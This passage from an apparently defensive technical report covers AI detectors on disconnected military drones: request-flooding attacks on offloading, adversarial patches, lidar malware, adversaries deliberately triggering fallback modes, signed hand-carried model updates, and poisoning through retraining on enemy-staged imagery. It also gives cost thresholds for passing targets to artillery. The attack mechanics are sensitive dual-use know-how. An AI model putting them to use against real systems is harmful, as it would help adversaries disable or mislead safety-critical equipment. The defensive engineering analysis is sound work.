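These attacks changed each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, whereas 1 step was enough with the complete model. An enemy listening for the drone's transmissions might learn whether it had sent a picture, but would struggle to show the drone the same scene 31 times with tiny changes.

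Gu and colleagues then simulated 50 senders, each making one request per second, with a larger model that could process 36.5 pictures per second. Normally about 46 percent of requests reached the larger model, or 23 pictures per second. When half the senders were attackers, whose requests all reached it, the load rose to 25 × 0.46 + 25 = 36.5 pictures per second, its full capacity. Without the attack, 99 percent of legitimate requests finished within 165 milliseconds; with it, that limit rose to 1,738 milliseconds. When the senders made a total of 30 requests per second, the attack raised the limit only 1.6-fold, so spare capacity is a good defence.

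The simulation left out the radio link, which would probably be the first resource to run out on a small drone. Sending one picture takes 8 seconds on the slow uplink described earlier. If a drone evaluates one picture every 10 seconds, its radio is busy 37 percent of the time when it sends 46 percent of them, and 80 percent of the time when it sends them all. The extra transmissions also make the drone easier to locate.

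### The price of Bounded Escalation

Gu and colleagues' defence, Bounded Escalation, limits what reaches the larger model without trying to recognise altered pictures. Each sender's allowance refills at 0.69 pictures per second and holds at most five. Unauthenticated requests can enter the queue only while fewer than 32 of its 64 places are full, and authenticated requests go first. An optional limit caps all unauthenticated senders together at about 15 pictures per second. If the service refuses a picture, the device uses the answer it already has.

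In the hardest test, each attacker posed as ten senders so that each stayed within its allowance. The times are those that 99 percent of admitted requests stayed within:

| Defence | Authenticated senders | All legitimate senders | Legitimate unauthenticated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowance per sender | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
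| Bounded Escalation with overall limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Adding the overall limit shortened the wait for everyone but raised the share of legitimate unauthenticated requests refused from 2.8 to 52.1 percent. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy for legitimate senders fell from 89.7 percent with no defence to 85.5 percent. In separate runs, the overall limit alone did nearly as well, with a time of 94 milliseconds and 51.9 percent refused.

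In a military network, every drone should have a key, and the enemy can attack through the camera. A drone that flies over the pattern would flood the service with authenticated requests, which have priority. Gu and colleagues did not test this, but the allowance per sender also applies to authenticated senders. If all 50 senders were drones under attack, they could send at most 50 × 0.69 = 34.5 pictures per second over time, which the service could just handle, though with long waits. The allowance therefore matters more than the priority rule in such a network.

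Refused pictures also get less accurate answers. The onboard model was right on 73.1 percent of unaltered pictures but only 28.8 percent of altered ones, while the larger model's accuracy fell from 90.6 to 82.4 percent. The estimate of 85.5 percent covers only unaltered pictures. If an enemy alters the picture and also jams the link, the drone has only the onboard model, which the attack harms more. The test used small photographs of everyday objects and digital changes, so the figures for vehicles seen from the air could be quite different.

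### Fallbacks for a unit with no link

A unit with no link can give up some of its abilities and keep the rest. These fallbacks are in rough order of how much they cost the mission:

| Fallback | What the unit loses | Evidence for starting it | Evidence for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another sensor | Detail or range | Repeated disagreement, plus a reason to distrust one sensor | Both sensors agree on known objects in a new place |
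| A simpler model or rule | Accuracy, some vehicle types | The main model stops answering or fails on stored test pictures | It passes the test pictures on time |
| Slower operation | Ground covered | Runs of late frames, or caps that keep taking effect | A sustained run of normal frames away from the suspect place |
| An operator's judgement | Time, and perhaps radio silence | Doubt about a report that someone will act on | The operator confirms or rejects it |
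| Holding or returning | Part or all of the sortie | Unreliable steering, or only enough battery to get home | Steering recovers, or the crew inspects the drone |

A second sensor helps only if the software can stop relying on the first. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) tested hidden malware in the lidar of a tactical autonomous vehicle. They had developed the malware in a closed setting with the manufacturer's support. Cutting off the lidar's data caused an emergency stop, and false obstacles made the vehicle abandon its mission. When the malware erased a real obstacle from the lidar data, the vehicle hit it. The cameras worked normally throughout, but the software appears to have relied heavily on the lidar to locate obstacles.

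**A simpler model or rule.** In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions and a simpler, proven one takes over when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simpler controller need not do the same job as the complex one. The small drone could switch to a simple rule: keep recording video and mark every detection as unconfirmed. This needs almost no computing, so the drone can do it for the rest of the flight.

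If processing falls from 30 to 20 frames per second, the drone can slow from 20 to 13.3 metres per second to keep the same number of results per metre. It then covers a third less ground in the same time. A deceptive pattern that is visible along 100 metres of the route also stays in view for 7.5 seconds instead of 5, so slowing down is a better response to a hot processor than to an attack.

Without a link, an operator's judgement has to come from a person beside the ground vehicle or from the crew after the drone lands. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it. The guidance is for infrastructure such as power and water plants, but the same problem applies to drone crews. GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the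 foreseeable future.

**Holding or returning.** Stopping can be dangerous. Vehicle engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle reaches by stopping or pulling over, but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that this state may still be too risky to count as safe. A drone hovering over enemy troops is one example. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the manoeuvre used to reach this condition may cause a collision.

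A fallback also has to begin while it can still work. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use a rule of this kind for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The robot uses its advanced controller only if:

*x*′ is in the safe region, and *t* ≥ *t*₀ + *T*

Here *x*′ is the state that the software predicts one step ahead, and the safe region contains the states from which the simple controller can still recover. The current time is *t*, the last handover to the simple controller was at *t*₀, and *T* is the minimum time before switching back. Without *T*, rapid switching between two controllers that are each stable alone could make the robot unstable. The design was tested mainly in simulation.

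Battery charge partly determines the drone's safe region. A drone 6 kilometres from base needs 5 minutes to return at 20 metres per second, or 6 minutes with a margin for wind. With a 30-minute battery, it has to turn back when a fifth of the charge is left, even if its detector has not recovered.

### Enemies who trigger the fallback

An enemy who can make a device cautious at will can stop its owner from using it, for example by playing a false warning that makes a robot halt. The emergency stop in Hallyburton and Pajic's test looked like an ordinary fault, so a crew might repeatedly send the vehicle for repair without suspecting an attack.

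*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes handing control to a trusted backup as soon as a detector reports a problem. This is sensible if the main controller might crash the vehicle, but it also lets anyone who can trigger the detector choose when the vehicle changes controllers.

A minimum waiting time makes this kind of abuse easier. Suppose three bad frames start a fallback that lasts 10 seconds. An enemy who shows the pattern for a tenth of a second every 10 seconds can keep the drone in fallback almost continuously, although only about 1 percent of its frames are bad. The drone should therefore move away from the suspect place before testing whether conditions are normal.

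Certified defences have the same weakness. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that attackers who tampered with training could consistently make the model decline to answer. It concludes that a fallback must handle the full workload, because the number of difficult cases in normal use is a poor guide to the number under attack.

Human operators are the easiest fallback to overload. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* that altered inputs can send questions to the wrong expert, human or machine, or send too many to one expert. An operator who needs 15 seconds per picture can review at most 240 an hour. Ten drones that each send 10 doubtful pictures an hour stay within that limit, but if an attack raises the rate to 100 each, the operator receives 1,000. The team needs to decide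 in advance which pictures to review first, such as those that could lead to a strike.

A drone that always responds the same way is also predictable. Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, steered consumer drones by using false satellite signals to exploit their safety responses. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) calls for responses that adapt to the situation, but it does not test its proposed design. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, let a robot choose among several trusted controllers, so it can recover without always using the most cautious one.

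The drone could limit its total holding time to, say, 5 minutes per sortie. After that it would leave the area and continue elsewhere, with its detections marked as doubtful. Limits like this shouldn't override a fallback that keeps the drone from crashing.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, blocks mission commands when its checks fail but still allows a few pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, returning to a marked position or asking for help. If the checking software crashes, the robot must not carry out the unchecked command. On the drone, a failed check could likewise block reports to artillery but still let it fly home.

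### A decision table for the drone

The drone should weigh the harm of continuing when something is wrong against the cost of stopping when nothing is. Let *p* be the chance that something is wrong, *W* the cost of continuing in that case, and *S* the cost of stopping needlessly. On average, continuing costs *pW* and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*S*, so the drone should take the precaution when:

*p* > *S*/(*S* + *W*)

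The losses below are illustrative, with a lost sortie counted as 10. The artillery row applies only if headquarters allows the drone's reports to be used to direct fire.

| Choice | Cost of continuing wrongly | Cost of stopping needlessly | Take the precaution above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep mapping, or fly home | 2 (errors in the map, but useful video) | 10 (the sortie) | 83% |
| Report a truck as confirmed, or look again first | 6 (a patrol investigates a dummy) | 2 (extra flying time) | 25% |
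| Pass a position to artillery, or wait for a person | 1,000 (shells hit the wrong place) | 10 (the target may leave) | 1% |
| Fly on with late steering commands, or climb and hold | 100 (the drone crashes) | 5 (a few minutes) | 5% |
| Fly on with a suspected fault, or land on enemy ground | 100 (the drone crashes) | 200 (the enemy gets an intact drone) | 67% |

If a burst of alarms means there is a 30 percent chance that the detections are wrong, the drone should keep mapping, look again before it confirms a truck, and hold any report for artillery until a person has checked it. A single "distrust the model" setting for all three tasks would handle at least one of them wrongly.

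The team has to measure how often the alarm is false, because the chance of a real problem depends on it. The figure for artillery harm is more a matter of law and command than of arithmetic. If the team raised it from 1,000 to 10,000, the threshold would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and in practice a person would check every report.

The formula assigns no loss to a justified stop, which is wrong if the enemy can cause one whenever it likes. Suppose the drone meets the same pattern on 20 sorties. Flying home each time results in a loss of 200, while staying and bringing back a doubtful map each time results in a loss of 40. Even when every alarm is real, the drone should usually stay and keep filming.

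### What to save and whom to warn

The crew can find out what happened only from what the drone saved. Besides one picture per second and the frames around each alarm, it should record the processing time, the temperature, the number of boxes and tracks, and any caps that took effect. It should also record the model version and why each fallback began and ended. Twenty numbers of four bytes each per frame take up only 8.6 MB an hour.

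NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with agencies from four countries, recommends recording where data came from in a signed log that people can add to but not alter. It also recommends using hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to detect later changes to the file. If each log entry contains the hash of the previous one, changing an old entry means its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

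A captor may also learn from the log where the drone has been and what it was looking for. The drone can encrypt each entry with a public key whose matching private key stays at base, so nobody can read the log from the wreckage. This kind of encryption can't protect the model, because the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them.

A drone can warn nearby units with a 100-byte message that gives the place, time, type of alarm and model version. Sending it over the slow uplink takes 8 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the time needed for a picture. The drone should sign the warning, which should expire after a set time.

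An enemy with a captured drone could send false warnings with a valid signature. Other drones should therefore respond to a warning with a minor action, such as saving more pictures of the place or viewing it from another angle, and shouldn't turn back because of a warning alone. Two matching warnings from drones with the same model are not much stronger evidence than one, because the same pattern can fool both. A disconnected drone also can't be notified that a key has been stolen, so each hand-carried update should include a list of cancelled keys.

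### Updates carried in by hand

A team can bring a new model to a disconnected unit on a memory card and install it in four steps:

1. At base, the person who made the change signs the complete package. The NSA guidance recommends this for revisions of training data, along with signatures that resist attack by future quantum computers.
2. The drone checks the signature with a key it already holds. If the check fails, it keeps its current model.
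3. It installs the new model beside the old one and runs stored test pictures, including known attacks, with the detector's later stages at their maximum load.
4. The crew compares the results, then switches models and keeps the old one.

The package must include the confidence threshold and the caps as well as the weights. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 would hide most trucks without changing any weights. Hallyburton and Pajic note that signatures on sensor software often leave out calibration and settings. They also stress that a file with a valid signature is authentic but may still be harmful, because someone may have inserted malicious code before it was signed. The tests in the third step are therefore necessary even when the signature is valid, although they could miss a hidden trigger.

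The old model is useful if the new one performs badly over local terrain. But devices often refuse older software because an attacker could use it to restore a known weakness. As a compromise, each signed update can list the earlier versions that the drone may still use. The crew should make the switch on the ground, using the stored pictures. If the drone switched back automatically after poor results in flight, an enemy could use a pattern that fools the new model to trigger a return to an older model that the enemy already knows how to attack.

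Returning to an earlier model doesn't repair a compromised sensor. If both the current and earlier models fail on live pictures but pass on stored ones, the crew should inspect the camera and its software before blaming either model.

### Retraining on pictures the enemy supplied

Pictures from recent flights are attractive training data because they show the real terrain and the enemy's latest vehicles, but they also show whatever the enemy put there. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. If a unit retrains its detector on what it films, an enemy can influence the training without breaking into a computer.

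Using the detector's own answers as labels is particularly risky. Suppose the unit collects 1,000 pictures, and 50 of them show patched trucks that the detector missed. If the unit labels those trucks as empty ground, 5 percent of the new pictures will train the model to ignore patched trucks. Retraining changes the weights, which might otherwise have weakened the patch, but here it could make the patch work better.

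NSA advises rechecking a model whenever it takes in new data or user feedback, and checking the data for malicious or inaccurate material before adding it. It also recommends not storing suspicious data. The unit should, however, save suspicious pictures separately from the training set, because analysts need them to study the attack.

People should label the pictures from enemy-held ground and, where possible, confirm the labels with another sensor or a later visit. The team can limit the share of training pictures from any one place so that one field of dummies can't dominate the set. It should then test the new model on older pictures left out of training. A drop in the score is a reason to reject the model, but a good score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

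A small unit will rarely have the people or time for all this. It can switch to another signed model it already carries or try a different height or angle, and send the suspicious pictures back to base with the next courier.
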